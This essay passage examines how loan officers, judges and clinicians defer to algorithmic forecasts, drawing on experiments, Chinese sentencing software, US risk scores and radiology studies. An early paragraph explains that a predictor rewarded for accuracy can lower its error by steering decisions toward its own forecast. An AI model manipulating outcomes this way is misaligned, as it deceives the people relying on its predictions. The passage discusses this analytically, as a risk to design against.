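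Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as match them. That seems dangerous for a bank whose only target is accuracy. Suppose its officers would approve 60 percent of certain files on their own, but move halfway towards any forecast they see. A forecast of 60 percent is then accurate, with an average squared error of 0.24. If the forecast is 100 percent, the officers approve 80 percent. That forecast is 20 points too high, but its average squared error is only 0.20. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why. The forecaster gains points both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable, and the second gain can outweigh the first.

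A model fitted once to old, unassisted decisions can't learn to reduce its error by influencing the decisions it forecasts. But if the developers try several versions on live files and keep the one with the lowest error, they may select the version that influences decisions the most.

### A forecast of generosity

This leaves open what w is when the forecast concerns the person's own choice. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) used the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division. They recruited 754 participants online in Britain and the United States and gave each of them 200 points, worth £2, to share with a stranger.

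The researchers had trained a simple classifier on about 15,700 decisions from earlier dictator games. It used facts such as age, sex, income and religiosity to predict whether a person would give at most 25 percent of the money, between 25 and 50 percent, or more than half. One group saw the prediction before choosing, in the form "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points." A control group knew the tool existed but saw no prediction. For a third group, an earlier participant who regularly used AI tools had decided whether to pass the predictions on.

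The classifier was right 61.71 percent of the time, and participants were told that this was 85.1 percent better than a random guess. The model was still weak. Roughly 70 percent of the data lay in the middle range, so predicting that range for everyone would probably have been more accurate. It also used no data on anyone's earlier choices, so "personalized" meant only that people with similar backgrounds had made that choice.

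Seeing the forecast did not measurably push people out of the predicted range. With everyone inside the range counted as zero, the control group averaged 2.9 percentage points below it and the group that saw the forecast averaged 4.3 points below, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.196). But the group that saw the forecast did give away less of the money, 31.46 percent compared with 35.83 percent in the control group (p = 0.019). The predicted ranges were too wide to register much of this change, because someone predicted to send between 51 and 100 points can cut a gift from 100 to 90 and stay within the range. A bank that records only "approve" or "deny" could likewise miss a change in the size of its loans.

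It is hard to say whether this was defiance. Gorny and colleagues had expected some, on the theory that people like to believe they are free and can protect that belief by acting differently from the forecast. Under this theory, even a perfect forecast changes what people do. The simple formula for R(f) doesn't allow this, because it assumes people react only when the forecast differs from their own view. Participants who scored above the median on a questionnaire about resisting pressure fell about 3.6 points further below their predicted range than similar people in the control group. The others showed no significant effect. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that an average effect close to zero can hide differences in how people react.

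People whose overseer had refused to pass the forecast on fell about 4 points further below their predicted range than the control group did, even though they saw no forecast. The difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another. Gorny and colleagues think these people may have been retaliating for unkind treatment. If so, people's reactions to a predictive system depend partly on how the institution using it treats them, regardless of the forecast.

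Gorny and colleagues also describe an older experiment with clearer signs of defiance. In 1975, Hannah and colleagues gave people a personality test and asked them to choose between pairs of card designs. They then told the participants that the test had predicted their next choices with low, medium or high accuracy. Participants told that the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those told it was low. The predictions were fake, and nothing depended on the choices, whereas a loan officer who defies a forecast is answerable for the loan.

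### A forecast nobody has seen

The experiments by Naito and Shirado, in which many people gave up a guaranteed dollar, suggest the opposite. They are based on Newcomb's paradox. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the participant will take both. The prediction is already fixed, so taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking Box B alone. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee the choice may reason that people who take only Box B tend to find $3 in it.

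In the second study, with 601 people, 45 percent took only Box B when they heard that an AI had made the prediction, and 42 percent did so after first chatting with the AI. Only 15.3 percent did so when a random generator filled the box. Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40 percent of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority. The difference from the random generator is a better measure of the AI's effect, and it was 27 to 30 percentage points in this study and 15 in the first.

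The participants' own estimates make taking only Box B harder to explain. Even if people treat their choice as evidence of what is in the box, taking only Box B pays more on average only when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the AI groups thought, on average, that it would be right about 62 percent of the time. At that rate, a person can expect $1.86 from taking only Box B (0.62 × $3) and $2.14 from taking both ($1 plus 0.38 × $3). The people who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI's accuracy significantly higher than the others did, so belief in its accuracy cannot fully explain their choice. Naito and Shirado suggest that people felt their future action was already partly settled and acted accordingly.

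The effect also seems to occur when humans make the prediction. In a third study, 303 people read stories with the same structure, about job interviews, mobile data and freelance work. They made the equivalent of the one-box choice in 10.6 percent of cases with no prediction, 26.7 percent with an AI prediction and 36.6 percent with a prediction by human experts.

In the fourth study, people played five rounds and learned the result after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Its apparent accuracy rose from 48.5 to 69.3 percent because more people began taking both. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling dynamic, but ordinary learning would produce the same rise, since people who keep finding Box B empty have good reason to take the dollar as well. Either way, an institution that tracked only accuracy would have concluded that the AI was improving.

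These experiments do not measure R(f), because the prediction stayed hidden until after the choice. Together with the dictator game, they suggest that people can move towards a forecast of their own choice or away from it, and that a single w for a whole office may not describe anyone there.

### When departing from advice has a cost

An officer may also follow a forecast without believing it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) distinguishes two ways advice can change a decision. The advice can change what the person believes about the case, or it can change what they want, because a mistake is worse for them if they went against the advice than if they followed it.

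In the earlier loan example, the bank gains $12,000 if a loan is repaid and loses $48,000 if the borrower defaults, so an officer who shares the bank's interests approves when the chance of default is below 0.20.

Now suppose the screen reads "deny". An officer who approves anyway and sees the borrower default will have to explain the decision to an auditor, and would pay $20,000 to avoid that. The officer's cut-off becomes

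12,000 / (12,000 + 48,000 + 20,000) = 0.15

The officer now refuses an applicant with an 18 percent chance of default. The officer still thinks the loan is worth making after considering the advice, and it would earn the bank $1,200 on average. The officer refuses because no one else would bear the extra consequences of being wrong.

McLaughlin and Spiess give an institutional and a psychological reason why people may be reluctant to depart from a recommendation. Doctors may fear a malpractice suit if they depart from the recommended procedure, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if every test was favourable. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and if they treat the advice as their starting point, a bad result after departing from it feels like a loss. Institutional pressure often makes following a "deny" safer for the person deciding than following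 an "approve", because nobody learns that a refused applicant would have repaid or that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

In this model, a decision-maker who faces no such penalty never does worse with advice than without it, provided they interpret it correctly. Once the penalty is high enough, advice can be worse than none, because people stop using what they alone know about the case. The harm is greatest in hard cases, where people are likely to be wrong whatever they choose, and agreeing with the algorithm is safest.

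This matters more for a forecast of the loan officer's own decision than for a repayment score, because the forecast does little to change what the officer believes. It can still put just as much pressure on officers to follow it if a manager asks everyone who departs from it for an explanation. The bank would then see officers usually following the forecast, even though they had learned nothing from it.

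Some field evidence supports the mechanism. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions, for instance by partly shielding them from blame if a released defendant goes on to offend.

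McLaughlin and Spiess propose that designers give the distorting recommendation less often, even in some cases where the algorithm alone would choose that option. They also propose a third answer, "don't know", for cases near the cut-off. If answering "don't know" carries no penalty, the designer can always find a rule under which the person and the algorithm together do at least as well as either alone.

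Withholding a numerical risk score can help for a similar reason. A score just on the "deny" side of the cut-off is weak evidence about which choice is better, but an officer who approves the loan anyway risks the same blame as if the score had been much worse. Removing the score loses little information and frees the officer to use what the applicant said in the interview. The benefit depends on officers not treating a missing score as a warning, and on managers not asking for the score later, when a loan has gone bad.

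### Deciding and predicting oneself

The forecasts in the dictator game began with "You will", and as Naito and Shirado note, "will" can predict an action or express a commitment to it. Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart distinguished the two in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958). People can become sure of what they will do by looking at evidence, such as their habits, or by deciding, which requires reasons for acting. Hampshire and Hart argued that someone who claims to know their own future action from past patterns alone treats that action as to some degree involuntary.

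A colleague betting on the loan officer's decision would benefit from knowing how often the officer approves such files. The officer, though, needs reasons for the decision, such as the applicant's six years without a missed payment. "I would probably approve this" is evidence that the officer will find such reasons sufficient, but it isn't itself a reason to lend. If the applicant is refused and asks why, the bank cannot answer that the officer was likely to refuse.

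In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Near the tables, the gambler remembers earlier resolutions and wonders whether this one will hold. The doubt may be well founded as a prediction, but a gambler who relies on past behavior to answer the question has stopped treating it as a decision. An officer who reads the forecast and clicks "approve" is in a similar position, except that the outcome affects someone else's mortgage.

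A person's past decisions are sometimes a reason to decide the same way again. Suppose the officer approved nine of the last ten applicants with similar incomes and debts. Refusing the next one without being able to name a difference seems unfair to her, and a bank has good reason to treat similar cases alike. But this reason comes from the earlier cases, and a forecast indicates at most that they exist. The officer would need to see them to judge whether they really are similar. If the model pools several officers' decisions, the earlier cases may have been decided by other people, for reasons the officer doesn't share. And if earlier applicants wrongly lost 10 points for irregular income, taking 10 points off the next one would be consistent but still unfair.

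People who know that their judgement sometimes lapses have a better reason to listen to the forecast. An officer who is harsher on Friday afternoons can learn something from a model that averages over the whole week. Goldberg's formulas usually outperformed the clinicians they copied, so when a person disagrees with a model of their own judgement, that is some evidence that the person has slipped. The forecast is relevant to what the officer should do in this case because the officer's usual judgement is a fair guide to the right answer. But the formulas' advantage was small, so the disagreement is a better reason to reread the file than to copy the forecast. Self-knowledge can also count against the forecast, since an officer who discovers a habit of marking down irregular income has a reason to depart from any model that learned the habit.

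Both arguments depend on a record of what the officer decided without the model. If the officer had copied the model's forecasts for a year, the ten similar cases would be copied forecasts too, and an officer who tried to stay consistent with them would be following the model.

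## How far courts follow the model

Some courts already use a model of their own past decisions. In China, judges and prosecutors can see a sentence predicted from earlier judgments, and in some places a judge who departs from it has to explain why. American courts mostly use scores that predict a defendant's behavior, such as missing a court date. A predicted sentence is much closer to the loan officer's forecast, but the careful measurements of how people respond to predictions come almost entirely from the American scores.

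### Shanghai's 206 system

Between 2014 and 2017, China's Supreme People's Court promoted a policy of "similar judgments for similar cases". The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019) explains that, under this policy, a judgment should be consistent with earlier ones from the same court and the courts above it. Courts turned to software for help, and Shanghai's high court developed the 206 system with the technology company iFlyTek. More than 400 officials from the courts, the police and the procuratorate (the prosecution service) advised about 300 iFlyTek staff on the legal standards to build into the system, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025).

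The project first focused on checking that each file contained the required evidence. To predict sentences, the system learns from past cases, extracting the punishment the law provides, the circumstances of the offence and the sentence the court declared. The declared sentence is a decision label, so the output forecasts what judges would impose, although officials receive it as a recommendation.

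*When Algorithms Meet Justice*, by Wu and Lin, describes how a prosecutor uses the system. The prosecutor enters the details of a case, such as a theft. The system compares it with past verdicts across more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. It then lists similar cases, suggests whether to detain the suspect and predicts the likely sentence. The prosecutor recommends a sentence to the judge, who decides.

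The defendant may see the forecast before the judge does. In 87 percent of Chinese criminal cases, defendants admit guilt in exchange for leniency. A prosecutor can show such a defendant a predicted sentence of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a plea. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecutor is using it, so they can't challenge its choice of similar cases.

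Wu and Lin studied data from Shanghai's procuratorate. Cases handled with the system took 23 percent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6 percent of those made without it.

That 10-point gap could arise even without deference from judges. Guo and Yang (2025), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*, explain that AI helps prosecutors bring their recommendations closer to the judge's final sentence. A prosecutor with a good forecast asks for what the judge would have given anyway. If this accounts for the whole gap, the judges are as independent as before, and the higher acceptance rate shows only that the forecasts are accurate.

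If the AI-supported recommendations are no closer to what judges would choose alone, judges are accepting 10.2 of the 34.4 in every 100 that they would otherwise have rejected, perhaps because they trust the software or have seen the same prediction themselves. That would be an added deference weight of about 0.30. The two acceptance rates are consistent with closer recommendations, added deference, or any mixture of the two.

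The AI-supported cases may also differ from the others. Prosecutors might use the system mainly for routine thefts, where judges seldom object to the recommendation. Chinese law also tells courts that they should generally adopt the prosecutor's recommendation when the defendant has admitted guilt, so the acceptance rate would be higher if a larger share of defendants admitted guilt in the AI-supported cases. Assigning cases to the system at random would address this. Separating accuracy from deference would also require judges to form their own view before consulting the AI, a safeguard that Wu and Lin recommend.

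Their clearest evidence of deference comes from their fieldwork, in which prosecutors who saw the predicted sentence first found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts called for a different one. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. The full article, Wu and Lin (2025), in *Access to technology, access to justice*, also reports problems with the output's accuracy and warns that officials may use the system to avoid responsibility. If prosecutors stay close to the forecast and judges accept most of what prosecutors ask for, the forecast can determine the sentence even if the judge never looks at the software.

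### Alerts for unusual sentences

A judge can ignore a forecast at the start of a case without telling anyone, but this is harder when software compares the forecast with the judgment at the end. According to the Oxford Institute, the high court of Jiangsu province has a platform that predicts a sentence from the case file and calculates how far the actual sentence differs from the prediction. The platform issues a warning if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold.

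Drawing on fieldwork and court documents, Luo reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that judges must justify such departures to the court's leadership before proceeding. Some platforms also propose a correction. Fan (2024), in *被敞视的法官* (roughly, "The Judge on Display"), reports that courts record each step of a case on the same platform where judges do their work, and that the records feed into appraisals that influence rank, bonuses and whether a judge keeps the post. Court leaders can look in at any time without the judge knowing. Fan concludes that a judge who thinks only of the appraisal does best by using less discretion and meeting the formal standard.

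An alert therefore discourages disagreement, as the penalty did in the earlier loan example. But a threshold affects some judges more than others. Suppose the predicted sentence is 40 months and the platform issues a warning when a draft differs from it by more than 20 percent, so drafts from 32 to 48 months pass. A judge who favours 45 months can ignore the forecast. A judge who favours 50 can write 48 to avoid the meeting, which moves the sentence a fifth of the way to the forecast. If a judge who favours 60 also writes 48, the sentence moves three fifths of the way. A judge who favours 90 may decide that the case is worth an argument and not move at all.

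In this example, w is 0, 0.2, 0.6 and then 0 again, so no single deference weight describes how judges respond to alerts. If judges trim their sentences like this, recorded sentences should bunch just inside the threshold, which a researcher with access to a court's data could check.

Requiring judges to give reasons for an unusual sentence does not in itself threaten their independence. Liu (2026), in *The Reason-Giving Obligation of Differentiated Judgments and Its Logical Elaboration*, treats some departures from similar cases as legitimate, because the principle of treating like cases alike isn't absolute, and asks what reasons a judge owes for them. American federal judges also have to explain sentences outside the US Sentencing Guidelines, which drew on past sentences. Reasons in a published judgment let the defendant and a higher court assess the departure. It is much easier for judges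 to abandon a departure when they explain it privately, before the judgment exists, to the people who appraise them.

The argument for alerts depends on how much sentences vary from judge to judge. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion"), examined nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The judge's identity explained 5 to 11 percent of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, a few departed from it significantly, and fewer still did so for several offences. Wu proposes correcting only the outliers.

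A defendant assigned to one of those outlying judges has a grievance. But the finding suggests that courts could review a small number of judges over many cases. An alert on every draft puts pressure on every judge, including one who is usually close to the average and has noticed something unusual in this case. Distance from the average also doesn't show that a sentence is wrong. *Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making* describes a model that learned from 460,486 Chinese judgments to predict sentences and flag the outliers. Its standard is the consensus in existing judgments, so if the courts have been too harsh on some offence, the model would flag a judge who is not too harsh. The researchers asked legal experts to check the flags in only two cases.

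Officially, the judge still decides. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 guidance bars AI from deciding in place of a judge and leaves the decision-maker responsible, but it also encourages software that warns of deviations. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, again told the national legislature that AI should keep an assistive role (Caixin Global, 2026). Judges are thus responsible for the result whether or not they follow the forecast, but if they depart from it, they may also have to defend the departure.

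No one knows how often judges defer to the model. According to figures Fan cites, 3,256 Chinese courts had software that automatically brought up similar cases by the end of 2021, but having the software doesn't mean judges follow it. Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) caution in *Automating Fairness?* that the courts' data are incomplete and their algorithms often untested. A judge might reasonably pay little attention to a poor prediction, at least until it triggers an alert.

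### Risk scores in the laboratory

American risk scores use outcome labels. They estimate the chance that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge decides whether to release the defendant and on what terms. The judge can think the score is accurate and still rule against what it seems to support, because the judge also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

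Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how such a score affects ordinary people. They took records of 47,141 defendants whom American courts had released before trial and trained a model on part of them. They then recruited 554 people online, showed each of them descriptions of 25 defendants from the rest, and asked for the chance that each defendant would fail to appear or be arrested. Some participants also saw the model's prediction. The others provided the unassisted judgements, so Green and Chen could calculate

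influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

where t is the average estimate for a defendant from people who saw the score, c is the average from people who did not, and r is the score. This is the deference weight w, with a separate group standing in for what the same people would have said alone. It averaged 0.61, which means that people gave the score more weight than their own view. They repeated it exactly in 40.8 percent of their predictions.

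The score improved people's predictions, but they would have done better by copying it. Green and Chen gave each prediction a mark between 0 and 1, with 1 for a confident correct answer. People working alone averaged 0.756, people with the score 0.786, and the score alone 0.807. Participants moved towards the score without being able to tell when they should follow it. Their ratings of its accuracy had no significant relation to how accurate it was on the defendants they saw, and people who were more confident in their predictions tended to do worse.

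They also followed it unevenly. When the score was lower than the unassisted estimate, it had about the same influence for black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. A score that treats both groups alike can therefore still have unequal effects, and an average w of 0.61 would not show this.

These participants were estimating risk for a small bonus. Unlike judges, they could not send anyone to jail and had no experience of their own to weigh against the score. The evidence from real courts looks quite different.

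### Judges who ignore the score

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring that a risk assessment inform every pretrial release decision. According to an analysis that Green and Chen cite, the assessment recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 percent of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then fell back towards its old level. Even at the peak, judges overrode the recommendation for at least 55 of every 100 defendants.

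If the rate had been 30 percent before the change, judges and the assessment would have disagreed about at least 60 of every 100 defendants. Judges would have changed their decisions for about five of those defendants, a w of roughly 0.08, far below the 0.61 in the laboratory. Albright's finding that lenient recommendations made bail judges more lenient is consistent with this because it concerns marginal cases, in which a judge could easily have gone either way. Recommendations can have a large effect in those cases while barely changing the overall rate.

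A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a cleaner comparison. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges received a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in only some cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found in the preliminary data that providing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions.

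The assessment may have made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men it rated as risky. It appeared to widen an existing gap between the sexes and had no substantial effect on racial differences. The analysis also suggests that the assessment's recommendations may be harsher than necessary unless a county places great weight on avoiding missed hearings and new crimes. If so, a judge who overrides a strict recommendation may be correcting it.

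Judges may have given the assessment some weight even if its overall effect is small. If a judge and the score already agree on 80 of 100 cases, the score can change at most 20 decisions. With a w of 0.25, it changes five. If three of those become stricter and two more lenient, the rate of cash bail moves by only one percentage point. Researchers therefore have to measure deference in the cases where the judge and the score disagree.

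*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the trial to compare the assessment's recommendations with judges' decisions, both in cases where the judge saw the recommendations and in cases where the judge did not. Judges can't defer to recommendations they haven't seen, so only the additional agreement in cases where they saw them could be deference. The Shanghai acceptance rates lack this check.

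Even a randomized trial may understate the effect if the same judge handles cases with and without a score. A judge who often sees high scores for people with missed court dates may start to weigh missed dates more heavily in the cases without a score, which would shrink the difference between the two groups. The judges also affect the estimate. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges with different biases and examined how those biases change the measured effect. A small effect in one Wisconsin county is therefore weak evidence about courts elsewhere.

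Some judges may use a score without being influenced by it. *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* (Feiner, 2024) reports on research by Sino Esthappan, a graduate student at Northwestern University. If a judge cites the score when it supports a decision already made and leaves it out otherwise, the judge will appear from the written record to rely on scores, even though the judge's w is 0. The score still matters because it makes the decision look more objective than it was.

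Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that AI decision aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. That finding may not extend to a predicted sentence with a deviation alert. American judges don't need a superior's clearance to depart from a risk score before they rule. The score also only estimates the defendant's behaviour, so judges can accept it and still reach their own decision. A predicted sentence leaves them much less room to do that. Measuring how much the pressure to conform adds would require a trial like Dane County's in a court that uses deviation alerts.

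### Drafts of the ruling itself

According to Luo, some language-model systems in China can now draft a judge's whole opinion, from the facts to the verdict, though this is still experimental. Judges at one Jiangsu court told Luo that their platform offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room to add their own views.

In 2026, the superior courts of Los Angeles and Riverside counties in California began testing an "AI clerk" that the company Learned Hand built on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, which draws on contracts and emails obtained from the courts, describes two rather different pilots. Riverside has a $10,000 agreement and has given access to seven staff attorneys, who mainly use the tool to draft research memos for judges. The court's chief executive, Jason Galkin, said nobody there uses it to draft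 tentative rulings, the provisional decisions a judge prepares before a hearing.

The Los Angeles court has a contract for the tool worth about $314,000. Six judges and their research attorneys use it to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to the court's executive officer, David Slayton. They use it mainly in civil cases, but the contract includes a plan to test it in criminal, family and probate cases.

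Accounts differ on whether the tool has been used on live cases in Los Angeles. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the testing uses motions already decided, separate from live cases, and that the court is months if not years from using such a tool. The contract permits testing on live cases, and both courts declined to say whether plaintiffs know if the tool is being tested on their cases. Samantha Jessner, one of the Los Angeles judges testing it, has described asking it which authorities control a question of California law when she needs to know more about a subject. That sounds like ordinary work on a pending case, but it doesn't prove she used the tool on one.

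The answer affects what the court can learn, because only a comparison with unassisted decisions can show how often the tool reaches the judge's result. A program can learn a judge's sentence length, favorite precedents and way of setting out the facts from old opinions. It might imitate these convincingly and still predict poorly whether the judge would grant the motion. Stiglitz's model of the Supreme Court, by contrast, estimates votes but writes no opinions. The Los Angeles court says it judges Learned Hand by the standards it applies to law clerks, including accurate research, sound analysis and "judge-ready writing". A draft could meet all of those standards and still reach a different result from the judge's.

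A complete draft ruling has to reach a result, such as "the motion is denied", so it recommends a decision and gives reasons for it even if nobody asked for a recommendation. Disagreeing with a draft takes more work than disagreeing with a risk score, because the judge has to write a new draft, or at least find where the argument goes wrong, rather than just choose differently. One Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously to CalMatters, feared that courts would start from the tool's first analysis and get stuck there. The judge had heard colleagues say that the tool could one day draft tentative decisions on petitions from prisoners who believe racial bias affected their conviction or sentence. The court says it has no such plans, although the contract would allow it.

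Daniel Wu's *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026) reports on a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges. More than 60 percent had used at least one of a list of popular AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22 percent, or roughly 25 judges, used AI daily or weekly. These figures don't show how much the judges defer to AI. A judge who asks it for a case timeline every day may be less influenced than one who asked it once how to rule.

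Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided on the judgment, in areas of law he knows well. Because he has already decided, the draft can influence how he explains the decision but can change the result only if he reconsiders. He also uses AI before hearings to suggest questions for the lawyers and find weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument, which could affect what he notices. Rodriguez, Jessner and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, all told Wu that they do not rely on AI to decide how to rule. Their statements deserve some weight because Green and Chen's participants could generally tell how strongly the score had influenced them, although it is easier to knowingly resist a number than a well-argued page.

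Two judges are known to have issued AI-assisted text without adequate checks. In 2025, filings by the federal judges Henry Wingate and Julien Neals cited cases that did not exist and included invented quotations. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, which the judges attributed to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Judges relied on clerks' drafts long before language models, so some of this deference is old. False citations are easy to catch because anyone can look them up. If a draft had cited real cases but reached a result that the judge would have rejected after a full reading, the lawyers would have had no such error to report.

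The disclosure rules in Los Angeles and Riverside won't help much with that, because they require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document. A judge there could receive an AI-generated draft denying a motion, rewrite two paragraphs and sign it, and neither side would learn that the judge had started from a draft that already denied the motion.

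## How far clinicians follow the model, and forecasts for patients who cannot choose

Courts seldom find out whether a ruling was right, but hospitals sometimes learn whether a diagnosis was, because a cancer that a radiologist misses usually causes symptoms later. Medical researchers can therefore measure how far doctors follow a program and whether patients benefit when they do. Most of the programs they have tested are meant to detect disease, but developers have also built programs that suggest orders using patterns learned from clinicians' past orders, which is closer to the loan officer's forecast.

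### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on a scale called BI-RADS, where higher categories mostly mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

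| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Nobody graded these mammograms without a suggestion, so the study doesn't measure the deference weight directly, but the last column gives a rough estimate. Suppose a radiologist working alone would grade a share a of the mammograms correctly, and switches to the suggestion in a share w of disagreements. The share of correct grades is then a + w(1 − a) when the suggestions are right and a(1 − w) when they are wrong. If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard and the radiologists switched equally often in both, the difference between these shares is w, which is about 0.60 for the inexperienced radiologists,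 0.57 for the middle group and 0.37 for the very experienced. The first figure is close to the 0.61 that Green and Chen measured when members of the public used a risk score.

A high w is sometimes reasonable. The same formulas imply that, working alone, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right about 49 percent of the time and the very experienced about 72 percent. The suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 test cases, or 70 percent. So the inexperienced group probably did better with this flawed system (about 62 percent) than without it, while the very experienced gained nothing. The harm falls on the patients in the 12 cases where the suggestion was wrong.

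*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), cautions that programs in clinical use make far fewer errors than this one did, and that no patient depended on the readings. The size of the effect in a real clinic is therefore unknown. Other studies have also found a difference between beginners and experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without AI marks. Some of the marks falsely indicated an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. On those scans, inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. For very experienced readers, the count was 19 both times. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a similar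 pattern among trainee radiologists. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant cases, while advanced trainees' accuracy remained stable.

A program can also mislead by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the program missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without it and 39 percent with it. These misses are omission errors, like those in Skitka's flight simulation. Experienced readers may find them harder to avoid than errors caused by a wrong mark, because there is no suggestion on the screen to disagree with.

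Some of this has little to do with the advice coming from an AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model gives an argument for its diagnosis, so it can mislead in more ways than a mark on a scan can. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using and questioning such models, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's ordinary recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases.

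Three other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 percent of the time with sound advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the flawed group's cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole gap in first-choice diagnoses came from the other three cases, where it would be about 29 points. Also, only about 70 percent of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors were planted, so the result concerns how physicians handle a bad recommendation, though a newer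 model would make fewer errors. Every participant had received the training, so the result doesn't show that it was useless.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarizes, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Together, the two trials suggest that physicians have trouble telling good recommendations from bad ones, much as Green and Chen's participants did with risk scores. Sánchez's explanation, which neither trial tested, is that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

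Real clinics may be different. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some physicians had a chatbot's help with their consultations. A classifier trained to tell their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot did little better than chance. The paper calls this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt what the model wrote. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test would not detect a physician who copied an assessment that most colleagues would have written anyway, and it could miss a few changed diagnoses among many ordinary notes.

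### When unassisted judgement changes too

Comparisons of this kind use the doctor working alone as a fixed baseline. A study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, puts that in doubt. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and detection software can mark suspected ones on the live video. Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

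Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days without the software, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations, or 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

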